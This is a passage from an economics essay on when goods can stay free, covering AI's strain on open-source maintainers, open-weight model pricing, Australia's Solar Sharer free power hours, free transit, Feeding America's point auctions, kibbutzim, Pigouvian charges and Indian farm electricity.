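The 12 percent saving matters just as much, and it seems low for AI that can write large parts of a program. In the model, if the costs of writing and maintaining a package both fell by 70 percent, the number and quality of packages would stay the same despite the lower reward. So the prediction of collapse depends on how much AI helps with maintaining packages as well as writing them.

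The paper's main example is Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation were down about 40 percent from early 2023 and revenue was down almost 80 percent. The company behind Tailwind sells ready-made page designs, which AI can now produce too, so the drop in visits may explain only part of the lost revenue.

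### More contributions for the same reviewers

AI also makes contributing easier. Koren and colleagues cite a study of 170,000 developers in which AI use was associated with a 3.6 percent increase in code contributions. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) cites research on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, which found that projects received more code but needed more time to coordinate integrating it.

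Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for the same pattern in 294 popular projects. They used weekly records from 2023 and 2024 to forecast activity in 2025. There were 6.8 percent more pull requests than forecast, or about 520 extra a week. Maintainers accepted about 40 percent of pull requests from people who contributed to a project only once, compared with a forecast of half, a relative drop of 18 percent.

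That fall has received most of the attention, but one-time contributors sent only about a twentieth of all pull requests. Regular contributors sent most of the extra ones, and maintainers accepted most of those. Together, the study's figures for volume and acceptance suggest that the projects accepted 3 to 6 percent more changes than forecast. The study doesn't show how many of these came from AI, because it compares years rather than contributors. Contrary to one prediction, reports of bugs and other issues fell by 8 percent over the year, although they rose sharply near the end.

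Maintainers' time is the scarce input. An hour spent checking one submission can't be spent on another, so an open project gives free access to a rival good. Afroz and colleagues note that the effort of writing a plausible contribution used to limit demand for maintainers' time, and AI has removed much of that effort. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying cash rewards for reports of security flaws in January 2026. About one report in six used to be valid, but AI-written reports had reduced this to one in twenty or thirty. If checking a report takes an hour, the average time needed to find a real flaw rose from about six hours to at least twenty.

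Projects have started to ration maintainers' time. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that Codeberg, which hosts free software projects, has banned AI-written contributions, and that GitHub has added ways to limit submissions from outsiders. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 people who work on open-source software and found that 73 percent were likely to tighten automated tests and 71 percent were likely to reject suspicious submissions without review. Only 48 percent were likely to use AI reviewers, which might save more time. Restricting submissions from outsiders protects today's maintainers but makes it harder to find new ones, since many maintainers start by contributing a small fix.

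### Free weights, scarce chips

An open-weight AI model is part free good and part ordinary service. Anyone can copy its weights, the numbers that training produced, but running it uses chips and electricity, which are rival goods. Volunteers could not easily have made the weights, because a training run needs thousands of chips working together and can't be split into half-hour tasks. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek paid for the training and gave away the weights, and they can stop doing so at any time.

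No seller controls the weights of an open model, so buyers pay mainly to have it run. This helps explain why open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones. Even so, they have not won most of the market on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues report that open models' share of tokens there rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back as developers took up new closed models, especially one from xAI. Most developers on OpenRouter build apps, so these figures may not describe other users.

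Competition hasn't brought all sellers to the same low price either. Companies charge very different amounts to run identical model weights, partly because some deliver answers faster. Of the open models on OpenRouter in late 2025, 137 had only one seller. A free design limits what a seller can charge, since a rival could always enter, but someone still has to own the machines that run the model.

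### Why music became a subscription

Streaming a song or film to one more person costs almost nothing, yet the main streaming companies sell monthly subscriptions. At the end of 2024, Spotify had 675 million monthly users. The 263 million who paid brought in almost nine-tenths of its revenue, and the rest listened for free with advertisements.

Unlike Wikipedia, record companies and film studios control copies of their work through copyright and can withhold them from anyone who doesn't pay. They also have larger bills. Netflix spent about $17 billion on programmes in 2024, and volunteers can't make a television series by each adding a piece in their spare time.

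Music also went through a period of nearly free access. After the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by roughly 40 percent over fifteen years. The economist Joel Waldfogel used critics' rankings, airplay and sales to test whether the quality of new music fell as well, and found no sign that it did. Koren and colleagues consider such an outcome unlikely for software, but it happened in music because the cost of making the first copy also fell. Recording and distributing an album became much cheaper over the same period, so musicians could keep going on less income.

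They propose borrowing the streaming model for software. AI companies would give maintainers a share of their subscription revenue, based on how often AI agents loaded each package, and users could still copy everything for free. But maintainers have already given everyone permission to use their code, so they can't withhold it the way a record company can remove its songs from Spotify. AI companies would have to agree to pay for something they can legally take for free. Payment by use might also tempt maintainers to split one package into ten, or to run agents that load their own packages.

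### From texts to loaves

A recipe can be as free as an encyclopedia article, but the bread made from it can't. At a dollar a loaf, the Wikimedia Foundation's $185 million would buy one loaf each for about half the population of the United States. The same money supports roughly 190 billion page views a year. Donors can fund a non-rival good because their contributions don't have to grow with the number of users.

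Peer production can still make the design of a physical object free, as the RepRap project did for 3D printers, and a free design lets more manufacturers compete. If robots also made materials and machine time very cheap, people might share printed parts as casually as they share files. The evidence from software can't show whether they would take only what they needed, because downloading extra copies of Linux doesn't leave less for anyone else.

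People do share rival goods when they have some to spare. Napster didn't store music centrally, so its users let strangers copy songs from their hard drives. Disks and internet connections have limited capacity, but sharing the idle part cost their owners almost nothing. A half-empty bus or a solar farm at noon has similar spare capacity, but a bakery that has to buy flour for every loaf does not.

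## What free electricity, transport, food and communal living show

Electricity, bus seats and bread can run out, so giving them away is a harder test of free access than giving away software. Governments, charities and communes have tried it. Some have kept a good free for years, while others added caps, point systems or prices.

### Three free hours of power in Australia

On 1 July 2026, the Australian government began requiring electricity retailers in New South Wales, South Australia and South East Queensland to offer households three free hours of power in the middle of the day. Retailers with 1,000 customers or fewer are exempt. The plan, called the Solar Sharer Offer, is optional for households and requires a smart meter but no solar panels. Victoria started its own version on 1 October (Vorrath, 2026, *Another state launches Solar Sharer offer*).

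Australia has so many rooftop solar panels that wholesale electricity prices are often near or below zero at midday, so generating one more unit costs almost nothing. Renew Economy's *The hours the market wants back* notes that this surplus is clearest in South Australia and Victoria and weaker in New South Wales. The poles and wires cost the same whether or not the sun shines, and they make up 39 to 54 percent of the price of the default plans set by the Australian Energy Regulator, according to its *Information Kit Default Market Offer 2026–27* (2026).

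To cover the free hours, the regulator estimated how much revenue retailers would lose, including money for the wires, and added it to the rates for the rest of the day, according to AER's *Solar Sharer Offer* (2026). Energy Innovation Toolkit's *Solar Sharer Offer* puts the increase at 1 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, depending on the region. This plan therefore recovers much of the fixed cost from people who use power in the evening, whereas a two-part tariff would put it into the daily charge.

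The government also capped the free power at 24 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what a household of five uses. Beyond that, customers pay a regulated rate. A typical 7-kilowatt car charger uses 21 kilowatt-hours in three hours, so the cap covers one car and a few appliances but not two cars charging at full speed.

### A household's bill before and after

A Sydney household that uses 20 kilowatt-hours every day would pay $2,807 a year, in Australian dollars, on an ordinary plan that charges 34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 89 cents a day. Canstar's *Power bill plunge* gives the Solar Sharer rates for the same area: nothing from 11am to 2pm, 64 cents per kilowatt-hour from 3pm to 9pm, 28 cents at other times, and $1.76 a day. During the 122 days of April, May, September and October, the household would also pay 28 cents from 3pm to 9pm.

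If the household uses 2 kilowatt-hours in the free period, 8 in the evening and 10 at other times, a day costs about $9.68 in the months with a peak rate and $6.80 in the others. The new bill is then

243 × $9.68 + 122 × $6.80 ≈ $3,183

The table shows how this changes if the household moves some of its use to midday.

| Plan and habits | Midday | 3pm–9pm | Other hours | Yearly bill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
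| Ordinary plan | 2 kWh | 8 kWh | 10 kWh | $2,807 | – |
| Solar Sharer, same habits | 2 kWh | 8 kWh | 10 kWh | $3,183 | +$376 |
| Solar Sharer, 4 kWh moved from night or morning | 6 kWh | 8 kWh | 6 kWh | $2,775 | −$32 |
| Solar Sharer, 4 kWh moved from evening | 6 kWh | 4 kWh | 10 kWh | $2,425 | −$382 |

Energy Consumers Australia's *The Solar Sharer Offer will be available soon* (2026) gives less favourable results for the last two patterns, about $320 worse off and $210 better off. Those figures match a peak rate that applies all year. With the four cheaper months included, both households are better off, but a household that changes nothing is still worse off.

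The regulator says that people who can't shift their use shouldn't be worse off, because it set the plan to cost the same over a year as its default time-of-use plan. In Sydney, both cost $1,893 for a household with average use. But only 8 percent of households in the three regions are on default plans. The rest have chosen other plans, often cheaper ones, and can lose money by switching to a plan with free power. *Why Solar Sharer has become the solar shocker* (Gilchrist, 2026) criticises the Solar Sharer plans as some of the most expensive on the market.

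### Who gains from the free hours

The household in the example breaks even if it moves about 2 kilowatt-hours a day from the evening to midday, roughly a dishwasher load and a warm wash. *Free electricity on offer soon* (Zinn and Dolnicar, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which most people planned to move only loads like these. Few intended to use timers, and people who are out all day struggled to see how they could benefit.

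Households save the most if they have large appliances that they can run at midday. *Solar sharers* (2026), by the energy think tank IEEFA, estimates that charging one electric car at midday saves $731 to $893 a year, and charging two saves $1,341 to $2,257. Moving an electric water heater from night to midday saves $577 to $1,028. Even a household in a flat without solar panels could save $366 to $644 with a small battery. But renters often can't replace a gas heater or install a charger, and IEEFA expects households that can't shift their use to gain little. It also found better deals among the free-hour plans that retailers already offered voluntarily.

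Part of a household's saving also lowers costs for the whole system, because less evening demand means burning less gas and eventually building fewer power lines. The rest is money that used to help pay for existing lines. If most of the people who join are car owners who move a lot of their use, retailers will collect less than the regulator assumed, and other customers may have to make up the difference.

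### When the surplus finds a use

In May, before the plan started, fewer than three in ten Australians had heard of it, according to Energy Consumers Australia, although 48 percent showed some interest after a short description that left out the higher rates at other times. By October, the plan was visibly affecting electricity demand. *AEMO says batteries, big and small, cutting power prices* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that the head of the Australian Energy Market Operator described a major leap in demand at 11am each day. *Stunning example of market working* (Renew Economy, 2026) also reports a major spike as households took up the offer.

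A jump in electricity use at 11am shows that people respond, but it doesn't show how many households have joined or how much evening demand has fallen. Some of the jump may also come from older free-hour plans. Retailers could spread the load by slightly staggering customers' free periods, but the rules fix the hours for each region.

The midday surplus may be shrinking. In late October, *Batteries start to drive up midday prices* (Leitch, 2026) reported that midday wholesale prices had risen over the previous 30 days from around zero to between $25 and $30 per megawatt-hour, or about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. This rise outweighed a fall in evening prices. Leitch attributes it to batteries, which buy power at midday to use or sell later. One month in spring is too short to establish a trend, but the rise matches what Menger described with German firewood, which was that a good stops being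 free when people find enough uses for it. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that used its full allowance would receive power worth 72 cents a day, and retailers would have to recover that cost from other hours.

### Free hours in Britain and Spain

Before Solar Sharer began, OVO Energy offered Australians three free hours of electricity, GloBird four and Origin one. *A Demand-Side Alternative to Renewable Curtailment* (Lopez Garcia, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how such offers change behaviour. It reports experiments with about 120,000 Octopus Energy customers in Britain and Spain. For five days in each country between June and September 2025, the company emailed randomly chosen customers a day ahead with an offer lasting one hour in Britain or two in Spain.

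Half-price electricity raised use by 14 percent in Britain and 7 percent in Spain. Free electricity raised it by 31 percent in Britain and 13 percent in Spain. Paying people to use more added almost nothing. In Britain, use rose by 34 percent whether the payment was 5 or 15 pence per kilowatt-hour. Halving the price had about half the effect of removing it, so there was no sign of the jump in demand at a price of zero that made the free Hershey's Kiss so popular.

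British customers mostly moved their use from the hours before and after the free period, with no clear increase over the whole day. Spanish customers seem to have used more in total. Both responses help absorb surplus electricity, but only moving use away from other times relieves the grid when it is busy. The average effect in Britain was small, about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour per household, though electric-car owners responded much more.

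People would have used most of the free electricity anyway, so each additional kilowatt-hour they used cost £1.21. In a separate trial in northern England, customers had to sign up first, which cut the cost to 75 pence because the company no longer paid people who hadn't noticed the offer. Solar Sharer has a similar sign-up rule. It also applies every day, which gives people a reason to set a timer or buy a battery, so its long-run effect could be much larger than the effect of five emails. Three of the four researchers work for Octopus Energy's parent group, though the team registered its plans in advance.

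### Free buses in Tallinn

Estonia's capital, Tallinn, stopped charging registered residents for buses, trams and trolleybuses in January 2013, though visitors still paid. As in Santiago, extra passengers cost the operator little except at rush hour.

Oded Cats, Triin Reimal and Yusak Susilo found in 2014 that passenger numbers had risen by about 3 percent in the first months. They attributed only 1.2 percentage points of this to free travel and the rest to improvements such as new bus lanes. In a later study, they compared the city's travel surveys from before the change and a year after it. The share of people who mainly used public transport had risen from 55 to 63 percent. The share who mainly drove had fallen from 31 to 28 percent and the share who mainly walked from 12 to 7 percent, so more of the new passengers had switched from walking than from driving.

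Both studies suggest that free fares had a modest effect, though they measure different things and a survey can't separate free fares from everything else that changed that year. Tallinn's fares had been low and its service good, so many of the people who might want to use it already did. A driver who has a parking space and saves twenty minutes by driving won't switch over a fare of about a euro. Over the following decade, driving to work became more common in Tallinn even though the trams were free.

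Fares had covered about a third of operating costs, and Tallinn gave up roughly €12 million a year by abolishing them. It got much of this back through income tax. Estonian municipalities receive part of the income tax that their registered residents pay, and thousands of people already living in or near Tallinn registered there to ride for free. City officials estimated that 1,000 newly registered residents brought in about €1 million a year, so about 12,000 would replace the lost fares. But that money came from other towns and the national budget. If every Estonian town made transport free, none would gain residents on balance.

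### Free trains, trams and buses in Luxembourg

Luxembourg went further and made public transport free nationwide for residents and visitors at the end of February 2020. Only first-class train travel still costs money. Fares had brought in about €41 million a year, while the system cost around €500 million to run, so taxpayers were already paying more than 90% of the cost. The government also no longer had to sell and check most tickets.

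The pandemic reached Luxembourg within days of the country abolishing fares, which makes it hard to tell what effect free travel had. Trams carried several times as many passengers a few years later, but the line had also grown much longer. Luxembourg still has one of the highest rates of car ownership in Europe. The many people who commute from France, Belgium and Germany pay for the part of the journey outside the country, and trains on some of those routes were crowded even before travel became free. Passengers on crowded trains might have benefited more if the government had spent the money on extra trains.

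### The American evidence

Passenger numbers have risen more in American cities. In a 2012 review for the Transit Cooperative Research Program, Joel Volinski reported that they typically rose by 20 to 60 percent within a few months of abolishing fares. Many of the places were small towns and university towns where few people had used the bus before. Chapel Hill in North Carolina has run free buses since 2002, and the university pays much of the cost. Austin, Texas, tried free buses in 1989 and 1990 but brought back fares after drivers complained about disruptive passengers.

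New York's transit authority made one bus route free in each of the city's five boroughs from September 2023 to August 2024. Passenger numbers on those routes rose by about 30 percent on weekdays and 38 percent at weekends. Most of the increase came from existing passengers who rode more often, much as in the Santiago trial. The buses ran slightly slower because more people were getting on and off, although supporters of free buses expect them to run faster when nobody stops to pay. The trial can't show how many passengers walked from a nearby route to catch the free bus, which wouldn't happen if every route were free.

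Boston made the busy route 28 bus free in 2021. Its passenger numbers rose by 38 percent that autumn, compared with a rise of about 15 percent on the rest of the network as the city recovered from the pandemic. Only about a third of passengers saved money, because the others had monthly passes or transferred to a bus or train that still charged a fare. Making a good free can leave people's spending unchanged if they use it together with something they still pay for.

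Kansas City became the first large American city to abolish bus fares, in 2020. Fares had covered only about a tenth of the budget, and federal pandemic aid made them easy to give up. By 2025, the aid was running out, and city leaders were planning to charge again. They needed the money and had to weigh even a small amount of fare revenue against cutting routes, although the buses were not over capacity.

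This choice makes the case for free travel weaker than the case for a free bridge in Hotelling's example. Spending more on an uncrowded bridge wouldn't improve it, but a city can use $10 million of fares to run buses every ten minutes instead of every fifteen. Free travel helps most where fares bring in little after the cost of collecting them, passengers are poor, and vehicles have empty seats.

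### Bidding for food with points

The cost of collecting payment matters less when the payment isn't money. Feeding America, a network of more than 200 American food banks, passes truckloads of donated food from manufacturers and shops to local food banks, which pay only for transport. But each truckload can go to only one food bank, so another goes without.

Until 2005, food banks waited in a queue. Headquarters compared the amount of food each had received with the number of poor people in its area, and offered the next truckload to the one furthest behind. The food bank had a few hours to accept or refuse. The rule gave each area roughly its fair share by weight, but it treated a pound of potatoes and a pound of cereal as equal. Headquarters also didn't know what food banks had received from local donors, so it might offer potatoes to one in Idaho that already had plenty.

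Feeding America then asked a group that included economists from the University of Chicago to help redesign the system. One of them, Canice Prendergast, describes the result in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Each food bank receives points, called shares, according to the need in its area, and uses them to bid for truckloads in sealed-bid auctions twice a day. The highest bidder wins and spends the shares it bid. At the end of the day, the system redistributes the spent shares among all the food banks, again according to need.

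Nobody can buy points with dollars, so a food bank with rich donors has no advantage in the auctions, though it may need fewer truckloads. Several rules protect small food banks, which don't have staff to follow every auction, by letting them borrow points, bid jointly with a neighbour or have someone bid for them. Food banks can also offer their own surplus for points. Bids can be negative, so a food bank can earn points by taking a load that nobody else wants.

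Food banks bid many times as much for a pound of cereal or pasta as for a pound of fresh produce, which many of them could get locally. Food banks with good local supplies saved up for a few valuable loads, while others bought large amounts of cheaper food. In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast finds that small food banks ended up with 72 percent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He estimates that the new system raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or about $115 million a year, and that the food travelled shorter distances.

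Prendergast infers that value from food banks' bids, not from what their clients ate or how healthy they were. If a manager misjudges what families need, the estimate includes the mistake. The system only allocates truckloads among food banks. Local pantries then give the food away, often with a limit per visit.

A queue could have used the same information if food banks had reported their stocks honestly, but like the laboratories asking for computing time, they would have had a reason to exaggerate their needs. Bidding with points removed that reason, so the auctions did what Hayek expected prices to do, among people who had no wish to run a market. Some food bank directors had opposed the plan on principle but later supported it.

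### Sharing everything on a kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli community, usually of a few hundred people, that traditionally owned its property jointly and shared its income equally among members, whatever their jobs. The first dates from 1910, and there are now about 270. Members worked where the community needed them and ate free meals in a common dining hall. The kibbutz also supplied housing, electricity, laundry, childcare, medical care and a small cash allowance.

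These goods cost real money to supply. If 500 members share an electricity bill and one of them runs an air conditioner all night at a cost of $2, that person bears

$2 / 500 = 0.4 cents

The other members pay the remaining $1.996. Likewise, a member who earns another $100 for the kibbutz gets 20 cents of it. Many kibbutzim shared equally for most of a century, even though, on this account, they should have collapsed quickly from waste and idleness.

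The economist Ran Abramitzky tries to explain this in *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018). Equal sharing works as insurance, since a member who falls ill or whose trade disappears receives as much as everyone else. Many founders also believed strongly in equality. Members knew each other well enough to notice when a neighbour skipped work, and they could easily gossip about it. Kibbutzim also screened applicants and made leaving expensive, because the community owned the houses and savings and people who left after thirty years took almost nothing with them. On average, members worked at least as long as other Israelis.

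Kibbutzim that shared income equally still lost some of the members they most needed. Abramitzky linked Israeli census records from 1983 and 1995 and found that educated and skilled members were more likely to leave, while people who moved to a kibbutz tended to have earned less than average. Someone who could double their income in Tel Aviv gave up a lot of income for the insurance that equal sharing provided. Members were less likely to leave richer kibbutzim because they would have given up a share in more wealth.

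The waste was mostly in small things. Members left heaters and air conditioners on, and took food from the dining hall to feed their pets. In the 1980s, high interest rates left many kibbutzim with debts they couldn't repay, and living standards fell. In the 1990s, many kibbutzim put electricity meters in homes and charged members for meals, usually giving everyone a larger cash allowance in return. People then used less electricity and took less food. Because everyone got the same allowance, members' incomes stayed equal, but each member now paid the full cost of what they used.

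Paying unequal wages was a much larger change. Kibbutzim began to do it in the late 1990s, and about three-quarters now do, usually with a minimum income and some support for old or ill members. Those with the most debt tended to change first, while those that kept pay equal were generally richer or more committed to the original ideals. Abramitzky and Victor Lavy (2014) used the different dates of the change to study its effect on students. Those in kibbutzim that changed earlier did better in secondary school, presumably because education would now raise their pay.

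### What decided whether access stayed free

The cost of one more unit explains only part of the difference between these schemes.

| Scheme | Cost of one more unit | Change in use | Who pays the fixed cost | Limit on free access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sharer | Near zero at midday, recently rising | Demand leaps at 11am | Customers, through rates at other hours | 24 kWh a day |
| Tallinn | Near zero off-peak, high at rush hour | Small rise, partly from walking | City and national taxpayers | Residents only |
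| Luxembourg | Near zero off-peak, high at rush hour | Unclear because of the pandemic | National taxpayers | First class costs extra |
| Kansas City | Near zero on most buses | Hard to separate from the pandemic | City and federal taxpayers | Planned return to fares |
| Feeding America | Transport, plus the loss to other food banks | Food banks chose different food | Donors of food and money | Points |
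| Kibbutzim | Full cost of each meal or unit of power | Fell once members paid | The kibbutz's own earnings | Meters, meal charges, unequal wages |

Tallinn and Luxembourg never needed to limit the number of trips because bus rides take up passengers' time. Time doesn't limit electricity use in the same way, since a heater runs whether or not anyone is in the room and a battery can absorb power all afternoon. That is why the Australian government set a cap and kibbutzim installed meters. Without any limit, free power can lead to much more waste, as it has on farms in India.

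Donated food needed points because there were never enough good loads for all the food banks that wanted them, not because food banks were careless with it. Somebody had to choose who got the good loads, and making a truckload free didn't change that. Of all these schemes, this one most resembles a society that has cheap goods but too few chips or too little well-located land.

Lack of funding was the main threat to free buses. Luxembourg's government gave up fares worth less than a tenth of its transport spending, and it can easily replace them from taxes. Kansas City gave up a similar share, but its budget depended on aid that ended. A free service therefore needs lasting income, even when nobody overuses the service.

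Of these cases, only the European electricity trials were experiments. Places that abolish fares may be the ones with the most spare seats, and the kibbutzim that gave up equal sharing were already in trouble. Successful schemes also last longer and attract more researchers, so a list of well-known cases is likely to make free access look better than it is.

### Free schemes inside a market economy

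All of these schemes also relied on prices that other people paid. Tallinn buys trams from manufacturers and competes with other employers for drivers, so it knows what a free ride costs and what else the money could buy. The Australian regulator chose the free hours based on when wholesale power was cheapest. Kibbutzim sold fruit, plastics and machinery at market prices and used the proceeds to supply their members. Their accounts showed when a factory was losing money, even though nobody inside was paid according to its results. These schemes therefore do not answer Mises's question about an economy without such prices.

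Feeding America gets its food from companies that produced it for sale and had some left over or mislabelled. The points direct that food to the right place, but they don't pay anyone to grow more. If all food were free, there would be no surplus left over from sales, and farmers would need another way to learn that families wanted more cereal.

The surrounding market also made equal sharing harder. Skilled members could leave a kibbutz for a higher salary in the city, which they couldn't have done if the city had shared equally too. But being part of a larger society made sharing easier in another way, because a kibbutz could reject unsuitable applicants and its members had chosen its way of life, while a whole country has to include everyone. When kibbutzim introduced unequal pay, many based it on what the same job paid elsewhere in Israel.

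## Prices kept for pollution, congestion and other harm

Even people who want most goods to be free usually want to keep prices for harms such as pollution, which economists call external costs because they fall on people who had no part in the choice. When a kibbutz member ran an air conditioner all night, the other members paid for nearly all of the electricity. They could at least see that expense on the communal bill, which did not include the harm from the power station's smoke.

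### Pigou's rule

The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the standard remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). People should pay an amount equal to the harm that each unit they use does to others. If a good costs nothing to make but each unit does $3 of harm, its price should be $3.

Suppose driverless cars can supply rides in a town at no cost, but each ride does $3 of harm through noise and fumes. At a price of *p* dollars, people take

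rides = 1,000 − 100*p*

| Charge | Rides | Value to riders | Harm | Value minus harm | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $2 | 800 | $4,800 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $1,600 |
| $3 | 700 | $4,550 | $2,100 | $2,450 | $2,100 |
| $4 | 600 | $4,200 | $1,800 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| $6 | 400 | $3,200 | $1,200 | $2,000 | $2,400 |

When rides are free, people take 300 that they value at less than $3. These rides provide $450 of value and do $900 of harm, so a $3 charge that stops them leaves the town $450 better off. A toll on Hotelling's bridge, by contrast, wastes value because it keeps away drivers who would have cost nobody anything.

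The charge doesn't have to be exact. At $2 or $4, the town still gets $400 of the possible $450, and the charge has to reach $6 before the result is as bad as free access.

The $3 charge also raises $2,100. If the town shares this equally among 500 residents, each gets $4.20. Someone who takes no rides is $4.20 better off, while someone who takes three pays $4.80 more than they get back. Residents still have a reason to avoid rides they hardly value, because they get the same $4.20 no matter how many rides they take.

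### A charge or a cap

The town could instead allow only 700 rides. If officials know the demand, the result is the same. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) asks which method does better when they don't.

Suppose every ride could be worth $2 more or $2 less than officials expected. A $3 charge then leads to 900 rides in the first case and 500 in the second. Both numbers are right, because the charge still equals the $3 of harm each ride does. A cap of 700 rides is too low in the first case and too high in the second, and wastes $200 either way.

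Now suppose the harm comes from crowding. The roads are clear up to 500 rides, and each further ride does 1.5 cents more harm than the one before, so the 700th does $3 of harm and the 900th does $6. The charge again leads to 900 rides or 500. This time it wastes $180 in either case, while the cap wastes only $80. For straight-line relationships like these, Weitzman's result is

advantage of a charge over a cap = σ² × (*b* − *h*) / (2*b*²)

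Here σ², the variance of the uncertain value, is 4. With each ride taken, the value of one more ride falls by *b* = $0.01 and the harm from one more ride rises by *h*. The formula gives $200 when *h* is zero and −$100 when *h* is $0.015. A cap is better when harm rises steeply, as when a little more pollution would make a river unfit for swimming. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, so one year's emissions barely change the harm from the next tonne, which favours a charge.

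Weitzman also finds that a charge works relatively better when there are many independent polluters. Those that can clean up cheaply do more of it, and officials don't have to find out which ones they are.

### Permits and equal quotas

Tradable permits combine a cap with a price. The government issues permits for a fixed amount of pollution, and polluters that can cut emissions cheaply sell their permits to those that can't. The United States started such a system in 1995 for sulphur dioxide from power stations. But trading can move pollution to places where it does more harm. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that trading is never the best method when the benefit of cutting pollution at one source doesn't depend on cuts at the others. For example, if two valleys each have a power station and smoke never crosses the ridge between them, trading might leave one valley clean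 and the other heavily polluted, so separate limits or charges are better.

Governments usually give or sell permits to companies, but could give them to individuals instead. In 1996, the British writer David Fleming proposed that every adult receive an equal number of carbon units, hand them over when buying fuel or electricity, and sell any left over. In the town with driverless cars, each resident would get permits for 1.4 rides. If demand were as expected, permits would trade at $3 a ride and each person's share would be worth $4.20, the same amount they would receive from the charge.

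Quotas like these suit an economy where few people earn wages, because everyone gets a share without buying it. A carbon quota also lets each person choose between heating, travel and computing. Garrido-Merchán's ecological budget needs some rule of this kind. The British government studied personal carbon quotas in 2008 and did not pursue them, partly because of the cost of running an account for every adult.

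### Why harm matters more when production gets cheaper

Suppose rides in the town used to cost $4 to supply and sold for $4. People took 600 rides, which did $1,800 of harm. When automation makes rides free, people take 1,000 and the harm rises to $3,000, although each ride still does $3 of harm. This increase is the rebound from a lower price. If demand responded more strongly, so that every halving of the price doubled the number of rides, a fall in cost from $4 to $1 would raise the waste caused by not charging for the harm from about $460 to about $3,900.

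The effect of cheaper travel on pollution also depends on whether the saving comes from fuel or labour. A car that uses half as much fuel pollutes half as much per mile, so total pollution falls unless people drive more than twice as far. A robot driver lowers the price of a ride without making the car cleaner, so all the extra driving adds to pollution. Post-scarcity forecasts rely heavily on saving labour, so the cheaper goods they describe won't necessarily be cleaner.

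### Free electricity for Indian farmers

In many Indian states, farmers pay little or nothing for the electricity they use to pump water onto their fields, but the pumping lowers the water table for everyone nearby.

Farmers in Punjab used to pay a flat monthly electricity fee of 50 rupees per horsepower of their pumps. In February 1997, the state made farm electricity free. In *Free Power, Irrigation and Groundwater Depletion*, Gupta (2021) compared Punjab's villages with those in neighbouring Haryana, which kept a flat fee. Between 1993–94 and 2000–01, the number of electric wells per village in Punjab rose by 42 relative to Haryana, and the pumps also became more powerful.

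An extra hour of pumping had cost nothing even before 1997. Free electricity mattered because it made pumps cheaper to own, especially big ones. When the water table falls below about ten metres, partly because of neighbours' pumping, ordinary pumps can't reach it and farmers have to buy submersible ones.

In Gupta's data from monitoring wells, the water table fell by 0.86 metres more in Punjab than in Haryana. But in the village survey, the average depth to water grew by 5.9 metres in Haryana and 3.9 in Punjab, though Punjab's increase was larger as a percentage. Part of the gap of 42 comes from a fall in the number of wells in Haryana, possibly because some ran dry. The evidence that free power encouraged farmers to buy pumps is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it lowered the water table.

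Punjab still extracted 26.32 billion cubic metres of groundwater in 2025–26, about 52 percent more than the amount available each year, according to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. Free power is one cause. Another is that the government buys rice, which needs a lot of water, at guaranteed prices.

### What would happen if farmers paid

Gupta (2024), in *Pricing Farm Electricity, Water Use and Efficiency*, simulates the effect of charging Punjab's rice farmers 5.5 rupees per kilowatt-hour, the average cost of supply. They would pump 59 percent less water, but their yields would fall by only 11 percent, because the last water they pump adds little to the crop. An annual payment of 5,927 rupees per hectare would compensate the average farmer for the loss. That is 42 percent less than the 10,211 rupees per hectare the state now spends on free power.

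Other states limit the harm by rationing. In Rajasthan, farmers pay very little for power but get it for only six hours a day. Ryan and Sudarshan (2020), in *Rationing the Commons*, surveyed farmers there and used differences in local geology to estimate the value of extra water. They find that the ration keeps average water use close to the right level or slightly above it, depending on how much weight people give to future water supplies. But the ration is the same for everyone, so productive farmers get too little water and unproductive ones use too much.

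In their model, replacing the ration with a price that covered both the electricity and the lost water would leave average water use about the same. It would bring gains worth 12 percent of a household's annual income, because the water would go to farmers who could grow more with it. Yet at least a quarter of farmers would be worse off even if the state returned all the revenue. Unproductive farmers with a lot of land above deep groundwater would lose the most. The state can't compensate them accurately because it can't see how productive each farmer is.

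Another approach is to pay farmers for pumping less. Hagerty and Zucker (2025), in *Conservation Payments*, tested this in a randomised trial in Gujarat with 989 farmers. Each farmer in the programme had a benchmark, and those who used less than their benchmark received

payment = price × (benchmark − use)

up to a maximum. If the price is 5 rupees, a farmer who pumps for one more unit gives up 5 rupees, just as under a charge. But a farmer who expects to use far more than the benchmark gets nothing either way and has no reason to cut back.

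Farmers in the programme ran their pumps for 22 percent fewer hours (margin of error 12 to 33 percent). The payments came to 6.1 rupees for each kilowatt-hour saved, slightly more than the utility's average cost of supplying one. Stricter benchmarks more than halved this cost, because the programme paid less for savings farmers would have made anyway and some farmers cut back further. Payments avoid the protests a new charge would cause, but they need funding, whereas a charge raises money.

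### New York's congestion charge

Since January 2025, most drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan's streets south of 60th Street during the day. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare traffic there with a weighted combination of other large American cities, and estimates that the charge raised average speeds in the zone by 11 percent. The gain fell from 15 percent in the first four months to 10 percent after that, probably because some drivers came back once they saw that the roads were faster.

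When a city builds a new road, extra traffic can eventually cancel the entire gain in speed. Charging drivers to use the road limits this rebound, because they still have to pay however fast the road becomes.

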